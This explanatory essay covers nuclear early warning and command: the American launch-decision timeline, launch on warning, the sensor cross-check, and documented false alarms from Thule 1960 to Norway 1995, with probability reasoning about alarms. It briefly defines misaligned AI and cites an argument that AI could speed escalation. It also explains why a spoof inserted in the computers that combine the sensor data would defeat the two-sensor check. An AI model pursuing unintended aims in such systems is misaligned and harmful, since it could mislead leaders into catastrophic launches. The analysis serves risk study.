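# Could AI trigger a nuclear war by faking an attack? Early warning, false alarms and nuclear command

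## How does a nuclear-armed state learn that it is under attack, and who decides?

Nuclear-armed states watch for missile attack with satellites and radars, and some plan to be able to retaliate before the missiles land. The fear is that these systems could report an attack that isn't happening, warning centre staff could be unable to rule it out, and a leader with only a few minutes to decide could order a launch. The other side would then retaliate, and a false alarm would have started a nuclear war. A Soviet satellite system accidentally raised such an alarm in 1983. AI adds the possibility that a person or a machine might produce one deliberately.

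Early warning means the satellites, radars and staff that detect and assess a possible attack. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American system, including undersea cables and aircraft that serve as flying command posts. The system grew piece by piece over decades. The Pentagon holds it to an "always/never" requirement, under which NC3 must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, whatever the conditions, and must never let a weapon go off by accident or without that order. This requirement does not rule out a launch in response to a false alarm, since the president would have ordered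 it.

### The American sequence, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the steps for a missile fired from Russia. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, which the United States keeps in underground silos, and then studied nuclear command for decades. The times are his estimates, not official ones. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half the time, according to the US Congressional Research Service. The right-hand column of the table assumes a fifteen-minute flight and counts back from impact, using the length of Blair's steps, to give the latest moment for each step if American crews are to fire before the warheads land.

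| Step | Missile from Russia (minutes after launch) | Submarine missile, 15-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the exhaust plume | 1 | about 1 |
| Warning teams report how confident they are | by 4 | by about 4 |
| President joins an emergency conference | 4–9 | from about 4 |
| President hears the options | 9–10 | before 10 |
| Ground radars detect the missile | 10–15 | depends on the launch point |
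| President decides | by 17 | by 10 |
| Launch order goes out | 18–20 | 11–13 |
| Crews check the order and fire | 20–22 | 13–15 |
| Land-based missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 15–20 |
| Incoming warheads land | 27–30 | 15 |

The first sign of a missile attack is the heat from the engines, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect. A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for only the first four to seven minutes of its flight. The satellites send the data at once to several places, including NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that guards North American airspace; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the US nuclear forces; and the command centre in the Pentagon. However, Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines close to the coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets.

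Software raises an alert automatically when the data cross a preset threshold, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*). Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the existing systems semi-automated because they detect and track, while human operators interpret the data. By the fourth minute, the teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. If their confidence is medium or high, someone calls the president.

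The call becomes a conference held in stages. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes an initial session to assess the warning, a "missile attack conference" to decide the response as the evidence becomes stronger, and a final session to oversee sending the orders, each with its own script. Jimmy Carter was the first president to take part in a drill of this kind, in October 1977. The National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024) records that the exercise simulated a surprise strike and that Carter may have authorised a retaliatory launch in it. The commander of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options and their consequences, mainly the expected civilian deaths in Russia, and recommends one. The secretaries of defence and state, the national security adviser and the senior generals join if they can connect in time. Blair noted that in exercises and real events they sometimes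 cannot, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

The president alone makes the choice, without needing anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule it. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a case that reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans from which the president would normally choose. Blair called the process "going to war by checklist". Lewis (2007), in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, quoted Blair's passage and disliked the term "hair trigger", but shared his worry about how people would perform under such strain.

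The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Blair's timetable leaves about seven, from the briefing to the decision. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm the attack and launch the missiles. These estimates are closer than they seem, because a president who waited until minute fifteen for radar confirmation would have only two of Blair's seven minutes left. An attack by submarine-launched missile would leave almost no time. If the president decided at minute ten, the first launch signals would go out as the warheads arrived. To launch all the silo-based missiles, the president would have to decide at about minute five, before the briefing on the options was over.

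Once the president has chosen, the remaining steps are quick. The president reads out identifying codes from a card called the "biscuit", and the Pentagon checks them. Brookings (2020) describes a further check by the crews. The order is about half as long as a tweet. It contains the launch time, the chosen plan, codes that unlock the weapons, and codes that prove the message genuine, which crews compare with ones they already have. A two-person rule prevents any single officer from firing. Even so, Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. All these checks test whether the order came from the president. Missile crews cannot check whether the attack that prompted it is real, so people higher in the chain of command have to establish that before the order is sent.

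### The independent cross-check

The president's main protection against a sensor error is a rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, which the US military calls dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the official wording, "two independent information sources using different physical principles", with radar and infrared satellites as the example. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echo. Radar can therefore help rule out sunlight glinting off high cloud, which may resemble a missile's plume in infrared but returns no echo in the right place. Satellites can help rule out a piece of orbiting debris that shows up on radar, because it has no exhaust.

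Suppose, as an illustration, that each kind of sensor produced a convincing false attack on one day in a thousand. If their errors were independent, both would go wrong on the same day only once in a million days, and the false attacks would still have to match in place and time. This calculation doesn't hold if something links the errors. Both streams of data go to the same computers, where software combines them into one assessment, and the cross-check between sensors would not catch a fault or an intruder there.

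The two sensors also report at different times, because they detect different parts of the flight. The satellite can detect a missile only while its engine is burning, so it sees the missile first but loses it when the engine cuts out. The radar needs a clear line to the missile. The American warning radars are in places such as Alaska, Greenland, Massachusetts and Britain, and the curve of the Earth hides a missile launched deep inside Russia until it has climbed and travelled far enough. Blair estimates that this takes ten to fifteen minutes from launch.

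For around ten minutes, an American warning may rest on satellites alone. Accounts differ on how far the response can go in that time. Saltini and colleagues write that the United States raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's timetable, though, the president has already joined the call and heard the options by the time radars first detect anything, and Hays remarks that indications from the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. Perhaps two systems must agree before officials formally conclude that an attack is under way, but the conference can begin on less evidence. If so, the cross-check can still stop a launch, but only after the president has spent several minutes preparing for war.

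### Launch on warning

None of this would need to happen so fast if the United States planned to wait before retaliating. Launch on warning means retaliating after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. Terms vary. Lewis calls this "launch under attack", whereas Hays uses that phrase for a response after the first explosions and "ride out" for waiting until the attack is over.

Firing on warning became possible with radars built around 1960. They gave about fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Warning satellites made the option more reliable in the early 1970s. In a 1968 history, Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and the land-based missiles, favoured firing on warning as the best answer to Soviet submarine missiles that might hit the silos first. The idea later entered the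 war plans of the Carter and Reagan years (National Security Archive, 2019). According to a 1975 report from the RAND research institute, which the Archive cites, Minuteman missiles would be high in the air about seven minutes after a president's decision. This is consistent with Blair's figure.

One argument for launching before an enemy's warheads arrive is that missile silos can't move and the enemy knows where they are. If the missiles would already be gone, attacking the silos would achieve little, so the enemy has less reason to try. A stronger form of the argument concerns the command system. Submarines at sea would survive a first strike, but the president, the Pentagon and the communication links might not, and weapons that nobody can give orders to are a poor deterrent. Launching early gets the order out while the means of sending it still exist.

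However, a president who waits through a real attack should still be able to retaliate, because the United States has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that it expects to survive an attack. In Blair's own timetable, the submarines begin firing at minute thirty-five to forty, after the Russian warheads have started to land. Waiting would mean losing many of the silo missiles, and perhaps some ability to command the rest, on top of the destruction that retaliation could not have prevented. But launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. Bombers can turn back, while land-based missiles cannot be disabled after launch, and Lewis stresses that the order cannot be countermanded afterwards.

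Defenders reply that the president doesn't have to use the option, can always wait for better information, and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack by Russia. That argument is persuasive in quiet times, but less so during a crisis or a conventional war, when the people in the conference already half expect an attack and an alarm would confirm their fears.

Official US policy has been to keep the option of launching under attack, but the Biden administration affirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on it, according to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*. The forces remain ready to fire within minutes. It is unclear whether that wording will last. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that there would probably be no new Nuclear Posture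 Review, the document in which administrations set out such policy, and praised the declared policy of the first Trump term. By August a less formal review of nuclear strategy was under way.

### Russia, China and the rest

Russia's system is similar in scale to the American one and also has a single person at the top. Blair held that comparable deadlines apply there, but Russian leaders may get much less warning. The physicist Theodore Postol calculated that radar would give them seven to eight minutes' warning of American submarine missiles, a third to a quarter of what American leaders could expect. Postol (2022) attributes this to Russia's satellites. As of October 2022, the newest ones watched the rim of the Earth, where a rising rocket stands out against dark space, and Russia seemed to have given up on covering the whole globe this way. The fleet may have changed since. If Postol's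 conclusion still holds, a Russian warning of a submarine attack would rest on radar alone, with nothing to check it against and no time to wait. Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that American plans add to the pressure, because the US requirement to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch gives Russia and China a reason to fire sooner in a crisis.

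China officially pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, and its NC3 is simpler and newer than the two Cold War systems. But China is moving towards faster response. The Pentagon estimates that China has around 600 warheads. bne IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* reports that outside analysts think China's new warning and command systems could support launch on warning for its silo missiles. China would then be a third state in which a false alarm might lead straight to a launch.

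None of the other six nuclear-armed states has a network of warning satellites comparable to the American one. Britain hosts an American-built warning radar and draws on US satellite data. Both Britain and France keep missile submarines at sea, so they can wait before responding. India, Pakistan and North Korea have little early warning of their own. Even with better warning systems, India and Pakistan might have only a few minutes before a missile arrived. Saltini and colleagues also see a weakness in the two countries' command centres, which are few and close to the capital. A state that cannot launch on warning has less to fear from a forged radar track, but false intelligence or a sudden loss of contact with its forces could be a greater danger to it.

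### Accident, spoofing, jamming and intrusion

A false alarm is any report of an attack that is not happening. It may be an accident, caused by equipment failure, an unusual natural event or an operator's mistake. Spoofing is deliberately making a sensor or data system report something that is not there. Jamming drowns a sensor or radio link in noise, which usually produces a blank screen rather than an imaginary missile, though a blank screen can itself be frightening during a crisis. Intrusion is getting into a computer or network without permission. An intruder may only read data, or may delete or alter it, and one who inserts a false missile track is spoofing through the computers. The difference between accidents and spoofing matters for the cross-check, because accidents rarely cause matching errors in two different kinds of sensor at the same moment, while a competent spoofer would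 try to cause them.

Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile warning systems have long used AI programs that apply fixed rules to sensor data and pass the result to an operator for validation. A machine-learning program works out patterns from example data instead of following rules that a person wrote. A language model is a machine-learning system that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the best ones can now write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that even without misalignment, present systems could raise the risk of nuclear war by speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders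 with information in a crisis.

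## How often has the warning been wrong, and how far should it be believed?

Early-warning systems have repeatedly reported attacks that were not happening, and nobody has fired a nuclear weapon in response. The well-documented cases were all accidents, but they are relevant to deliberate fakery because a forger would have to get past the checks that exposed these errors.

| Alarm | What the system reported | How far the alert went | What exposed the error |
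|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, Greenland, October 1960 | A massive Soviet missile attack, with 99.9% certainty | NORAD; accounts differ on how much alarm followed | An engineer recognised radar echoes from the moon |
| NORAD, November 1979 | A mass attack, including over 200 submarine missiles | Threat assessment conference; fighters and the president's flying command post took off | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |
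| US command centres, June 1980 | Anything from 2 to 2,020 missiles, with different numbers at different centres | Threat assessment conference; bomber crews started their engines | Satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the numbers made no sense |
| Serpukhov-15, near Moscow, September 1983 | Five missiles from the United States | The duty officer's superiors, and perhaps the General Staff | The duty officer doubted so small an attack, and no radar confirmed it |
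| Northern Russia, January 1995 | One missile resembling an American submarine missile | President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, or only the warning centre | The rocket was heading away from Russia |

### The moon over Greenland

The US Air Force built the radar at Thule, in north-west Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study by Ray, dates its initial operation to 1 October 1960, before engineers had finished calibrating it. Four days later the radar detected something large coming over the horizon where a Soviet attack would be expected. NORAD received a warning with a stated certainty of 99.9%.

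Accounts of the next few minutes differ. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) notes that some describe the staff calmly checking the system, while others describe something close to panic. The magazine article *Reaching for the Moon* (Time) gives one of the more dramatic versions, with bombers poised on the runways. Someone telephoned Brainerd Holmes, the manager of the radar project, at home, and he realised from the description of the signals that the radar's pulses had travelled to the rising moon and back.

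The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but nobody had thought of the moon. Engineers fixed the problem within weeks. On the night of the alarm, NORAD had no warning satellites to check the radar against, so its staff had to rely on technical knowledge and the political situation. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York, which made an attack on the United States implausible.

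### Test data and a faulty chip

By 1979 the United States had satellites as well as radars. On 9 November, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had somehow entered the live system, and the computers automatically passed it on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, described what followed in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

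NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false. But Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received data directly from some of the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed that this data did not match the warning. The screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false.

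Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the president's flying command post, without him on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) contradicts this, describing missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown's version deserves more weight because he reported to the president within two weeks, though he also had a reason to be reassuring. His timing is less certain. A later National Security Archive posting says that 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and that NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way.

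The most famous story about that day rests on weak evidence. Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later ran the CIA, wrote that a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with news of 250 missiles, then 2,200. Gates wrote that Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned it was a mistake. But Gates had the story second-hand, and no such call appears in Brown's memo.

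Documents do support a similar call five weeks earlier, to Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom. At four in the morning on 3 October, the Pentagon told Odom that a warning system had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes remaining, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The system's radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

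According to the Archive, the simulation on 9 November was software that NORAD was using to test its computers, and nobody could explain how it reached the live display. The Archive therefore considers newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that engineers could not reproduce the failure, and he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for money for a separate computer to run such tests, but was refused. It later built a separate test facility, according to the congressional auditors' *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO).

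The alarms of 1980 began in the links between command centres. NORAD sent the other centres a constant stream of messages to check that the lines were working. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip, worth less than fifty cents, randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they received their data by another route, and NORAD had no display of what its equipment was sending out.

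Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pieced together the sequence from declassified documents that do not fully agree. On 28 May, 2,020 missiles appeared for six seconds at Strategic Air Command, and 9,000 appeared briefly at the Pentagon's alternate command centre. Nobody raised an alert. The longer alarm came in the early hours of 3 June:

| Time | Event |
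|---|---|
| 2.25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2.27 | Its duty officer orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2.28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything; the display clears soon afterwards and the crews shut down their engines |
| 2.31 | The display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2.37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
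| 2.39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command centres; a display then shows 220 missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 2.49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people |
| 2.51 | The Pacific Command's flying command post takes off |
| 2.58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), states that the command posts realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different centres were receiving different numbers.

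NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missiles appeared again. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft a second time. Ending the alert took seventeen minutes, although the command centres had conferred for only about two minutes.

After these alarms, NORAD removed the missile numbers from its test message and gave its staff a display of what they were transmitting. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The chip may not fully explain the alarms. Podvig points out that stray twos cannot account for a report of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or of six on 6 June, and Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

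### Petrov and the five missiles

Much of what historians know about the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 comes from interviews that Stanislav Petrov gave years later. That night he was in charge of the control centre for Oko, a new satellite system, at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow. Shortly after midnight, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Relations with Washington were dangerously bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.

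The satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth as seen from orbit, so that the atmosphere would absorb sunlight that could cause false signals. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that at the moment of the alarm the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line. Their best guess is that, at this angle, high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors, producing a new "launch" each time another cloud caught the light. This could happen only around the equinox.

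Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. He had no confirmation from radar, and the staff who watched the satellite's pictures could not see any missiles. Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer and became suspicious when it gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which should not have been possible in those conditions. Readings from other satellites matched the alarm, but those satellites used the same kind of sensor, so their agreement was weak evidence.

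Petrov still wasn't certain. He later put the odds at "50/50" and told an interviewer quoted in the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure. He had to wait about fifteen minutes to find out whether he was right.

Some Russian accounts give Petrov a much smaller role. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (PIR Center, 2020), from a Moscow research organisation, quotes Vasily Lata, a retired general, who says the satellites were still being tested and their data did not yet feed into decisions about retaliation. Petrov's duty was to report the signal to the main warning centre, which would check it against other sensors before telling the leadership. The article is hostile to Petrov and relies heavily on one general's letter. But its description of the chain of command is plausible, and Forden and colleagues also think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically,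 whatever Petrov did.

Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, holds that the Soviet Union's standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating. On this view, even if Petrov had confirmed the attack and everyone above him had believed it, the result would have been at most a preliminary command that made the forces ready to receive a launch order. That would still have been dangerous, because American intelligence might have noticed the preparations, and Soviet leaders would have been waiting for explosions, believing an attack was on its way.

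### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from the coast of Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews detected a real rocket but misjudged its purpose. Norway had told more than thirty countries, including Russia, about the launch, but the notice did not reach the radar crews.

Petrov's rule about small attacks would not have helped the Russian crews, because Russian officers thought that a real attack might begin with a single missile. Its warhead would explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before the main force arrived. The rocket's path resembled that of a Trident, an American submarine missile, but the crews recognised within minutes that it was flying towards the Arctic island of Spitsbergen and posed no threat to Russia.

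Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) collects the competing accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, agreed that the alert had reached the briefcase but wrote that the system returned to normal within minutes and that missile crews reportedly never received the alert.

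Podvig doubts that the alarm went beyond the command centre of the early-warning forces. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the following day, and rates the danger at three out of ten. The military had reasons to exaggerate, since the war in Chechnya had embarrassed it and the branch that ran the warning system was trying to avoid a takeover by the missile forces. The evidence does not settle whether the briefcase was open during the flight, but in neither version was anyone preparing to fire.

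### How often alarms happened

These cases were the rare ones that got past the routine checks. American duty officers dealt with unclear signals every day, by holding a "missile display conference" between the command centres. Hart and Goldwater published the counts for eighteen months:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
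| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

The 3,703 routine conferences averaged almost seven a day. Most never suggested an attack on North America, so the total is not a count of false alarms. They dealt with real missile launches that threatened nobody, natural sources of heat that resembled a missile's plume, and changes to the sensors that might produce odd readings. Because the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every real launch, they also picked up a great many other signals that somebody had to check.

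A possible threat to North America came up about twice a week, but only four events in the eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference. Three were the rocket body of October 1979, the test data of November 1979 and the faulty chip of June 1980. The fourth came in March 1980, when a Soviet submarine fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during an exercise. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski the next day, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that the projected area in which one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

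These totals leave out some computer faults. NORAD told the senators that a computer or communications device sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. There are no comparable public counts for the Soviet Union, or for either country in recent years. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 without leading to alerts.

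### How close did these alarms come to war?

Hart and Goldwater were emphatic that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980. The machines had produced false information, but people had recognised it as false and done nothing irreversible. They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, because the aircraft needed time to escape an attack and could not carry one out without a separate order. Peter Huessy, a defence commentator, relies on their report in Warrior Maven to argue that talk of a near miss is greatly exaggerated, and stresses that no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

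Brown was more worried in private than in public. In a memo of 7 June, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". Six days later, in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), he suggested answers for the press, including that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. He expressed confidence in the human safeguards in both memos, but four successes in eighteen months were too few to justify saying "no chance".

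Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that officials drew too much comfort from the outcome. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his case, a false alarm might have gone differently if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation. The Pentagon blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape, he argues, and so avoided asking why such small faults could spread so far through the system. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, complained of "complacency" about alarms that were "not a rare occurrence".

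Podvig is sceptical about the 1995 alarm, but he judges the American response in June 1980 more harshly than the senators did. NORAD had reported by 2.28 that no sensor had detected anything, yet the alarm continued for another half an hour and rose to a higher level. Podvig thinks the senators were far too generous in explaining the threat assessment conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The officers had checklists for responding to incoming missiles, and no item allowed them to say that they did not trust the display.

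These positions are compatible. Huessy and the senators are right that the evidence does not show a leader close to ordering a launch in any of the five cases. How much protection was left is harder to judge. In 1979 and 1980 the errors were crude, and people could check them against sensors that were working properly. In 1983 there was no such check when Petrov made his report. The remaining protections were his own judgement, the people above him and a policy of waiting for explosions. A state that plans to launch on warning would not have that policy.

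After the staff decided on 3 June that the data were false, there was "an air of confusion" while they looked for the source. Senators Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the same people could have recognised a real attack if false data had come first, a problem that most accounts of the incident leave out. An enemy might therefore gain from false alarms even if nobody believed them. Brown was also concerned that people would learn to ignore a real alarm after repeated false ones.

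### How much should one alarm change a leader's mind?

The Thule warning came with a reported certainty of 99.9%, but a sensor can only measure how closely a signal resembles an attack. The chance that an attack is really happening also depends on how likely one was before the alarm and how often the system produces an equally convincing report by mistake.

If the sensors always detect a real attack, the relation is simple:

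**odds of a real attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm ÷ chance of a false report**

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of the cross-check, that each of the two kinds of sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a convincing false attack on any day, independently of the other, and that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 on a day of severe crisis and 1 in 1,000,000 on a day of peace.

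In a million days of crisis, about 1,000 would bring a real attack, and on about 1,000 others the satellites would falsely report one. A president who knew only that the satellites had reported an attack should therefore think it about 50% likely to be real. The satellites and radars would both report a false attack on only one day in the million, compared with 1,000 days of real attack, so if the radars agreed with the satellites, the chance would rise to 99.9%.

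If a million days brought one real attack and 1,000 false alarms from the satellites, a satellite alarm alone would have about a 0.1% chance of being real. Even if the radars also showed an attack, the chance would be only 50%, because both systems would give a false alarm at the same time once in that period.

| What has happened | Chance that the attack is real, in a crisis | Chance that the attack is real, in peacetime |
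|---|---|---|
| One kind of sensor reports an attack | 50% | 0.1% |
| Both kinds agree, and their errors are independent | 99.9% | 50% |
| Both agree, but a shared fault misleads both on 1 day in 100,000 | 99% | 8% |
| Both agree, but a spoof that fools both is as likely as a real attack | 50% | 33% |

The same report from the same sensor means very different things in the two columns. In November 1979, officers were sceptical from the start because tension was fairly low, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. They were right to take the low tension into account. Petrov had much less reason to assume that an alarm must be a mistake. False alarms are most dangerous in a crisis, even if they are no more frequent then, because people have good grounds to believe them.

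The last two rows drop the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If a single fault can mislead both sensors, it will cause nearly all the false agreements, so the rarity of coincidences hardly matters. In the formula, the chance of a false report becomes the chance of a coincidence plus the chance of a shared fault. If a spoof is as likely as a real attack, a million days of crisis would contain 1,000 real attacks, 1,000 spoofs and one coincidence. Agreement between the two sensors would then be no stronger evidence of an attack than a report from one sensor was before. A third kind of sensor would not help if the spoof fooled it too. Merely believing that such a spoof is possible should lower a leader's confidence in any warning, including a true one.

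A shared fault has already caused a false alarm, in November 1979. The satellites and radars were working properly, but the false attack entered through the computers that combined their data. Anyone who saw only NORAD's screen would have seen several sensors appear to agree. The direct feeds to the other command centres exposed the error because they bypassed those computers. So the cross-check protects against a shared fault only if people can look at each sensor's data separately.

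The calculation also treats an alarm as a plain yes or no, but real alarms contain other information, such as the number of missiles, which Petrov took into account. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that only one real surprise attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms from sunlight usually show a handful. The odds of a real attack would then fall by a factor of about a hundred, and an alarm that had looked 50% likely to be real would be only 1% likely. The officers of June 1980 reasoned similarly when they noticed that some of the reported missiles had supposedly landed without exploding. Chatham House accepts that programmers could write a rule about numbers into warning software, but doubts that they could foresee every odd case. Such clues work because accidents do not usually resemble a sensible war plan, but someone deliberately faking an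 attack could imitate one.

None of the real probabilities are known, especially the probability of an attack on a particular day. If a president believes that an alarm has a 50% chance of being real, the decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A country with a second-strike force could still retaliate after waiting, so it has a strong reason to require much better than even odds that the alarm is real before launching. That reason is weaker for a country that expects to lose its whole arsenal in the first strike.

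### What can survived alarms prove?

False alarms that ended safely are some evidence that the next one will too, but only limited evidence. If each of the four alarms of 1979 and 1980 that reached a threat assessment conference had carried a 50% chance of ending in a nuclear launch, the United States would have had only about a 6% chance of getting through all four. Anyone who thought the danger was that high should lower their estimate. But with a 10% chance each time, it would have got through all four about two times in three, and with a 1% chance, 96% of the time. Because four safe endings would be very likely whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, they give little basis for choosing between those estimates.

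Counting more alarms helps less than it seems to, because the alarms were not equally dangerous. There were 147 conferences about possible threats in the same eighteen months, and most ended quickly because the missile was plainly going somewhere else. If all 147 had been equally dangerous, their safe endings would make a risk above about 2% each unlikely, but the easy cases reveal little about how people would handle a persistent alarm during a war.

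The historical record is also biased. If an alarm in 1983 had led to an all-out nuclear war, there might be few historians left to write about it. Anyone able to study the question will nearly always find that every past alarm ended safely, whether the system was sound or people were lucky. This bias does not affect the lower stages in the same way. If alarms had often reached the president, and presidents had often come close to launching, survivors would probably have found many such episodes. The American record up to October 1980 contains no missile attack conference. This is better evidence of safety than the absence of war, although it comes from one country and does not cover the years since.

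Several researchers have tried to turn evidence of this kind into a yearly probability of accidental nuclear war, including Wallace, Crissey and Sennott in 1986 and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler in 2013. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of serious false alarms in a year by the chance that the checks fail to expose one in time, and by the chance that a leader who believed it would launch. The alarm counts give some basis for the first figure, and the record of how long alarms lasted gives a little for the second. The third has to come from judgement, because no leader is known to have faced a false attack that the warning staff had confirmed.

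The estimated risk depends heavily on how likely a serious alarm is to lead to a launch. Four serious alarms in eighteen months is about 2.7 a year. If one in 1,000 led to a launch, there would be an accidental nuclear war roughly every 375 years on average. If one in 100,000 did, the average would be roughly 37,500 years. None of the alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to a launch, but that outcome would be almost equally likely with either probability. The frequency of alarms may also have changed. NORAD fixed the faults behind its worst alarms, but new equipment can fail in unforeseen ways, as the Thule radar did in its first week.

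An estimate based on accidents would also be a poor guide to deliberate false alarms. Dividing the number of past accidents by the number of years makes sense if accidents happen more or less at random. But someone faking an attack could wait for a crisis, when leaders already expect one, and could try again after a failure.

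## Could a false attack be made to appear, and would AI make that easier?

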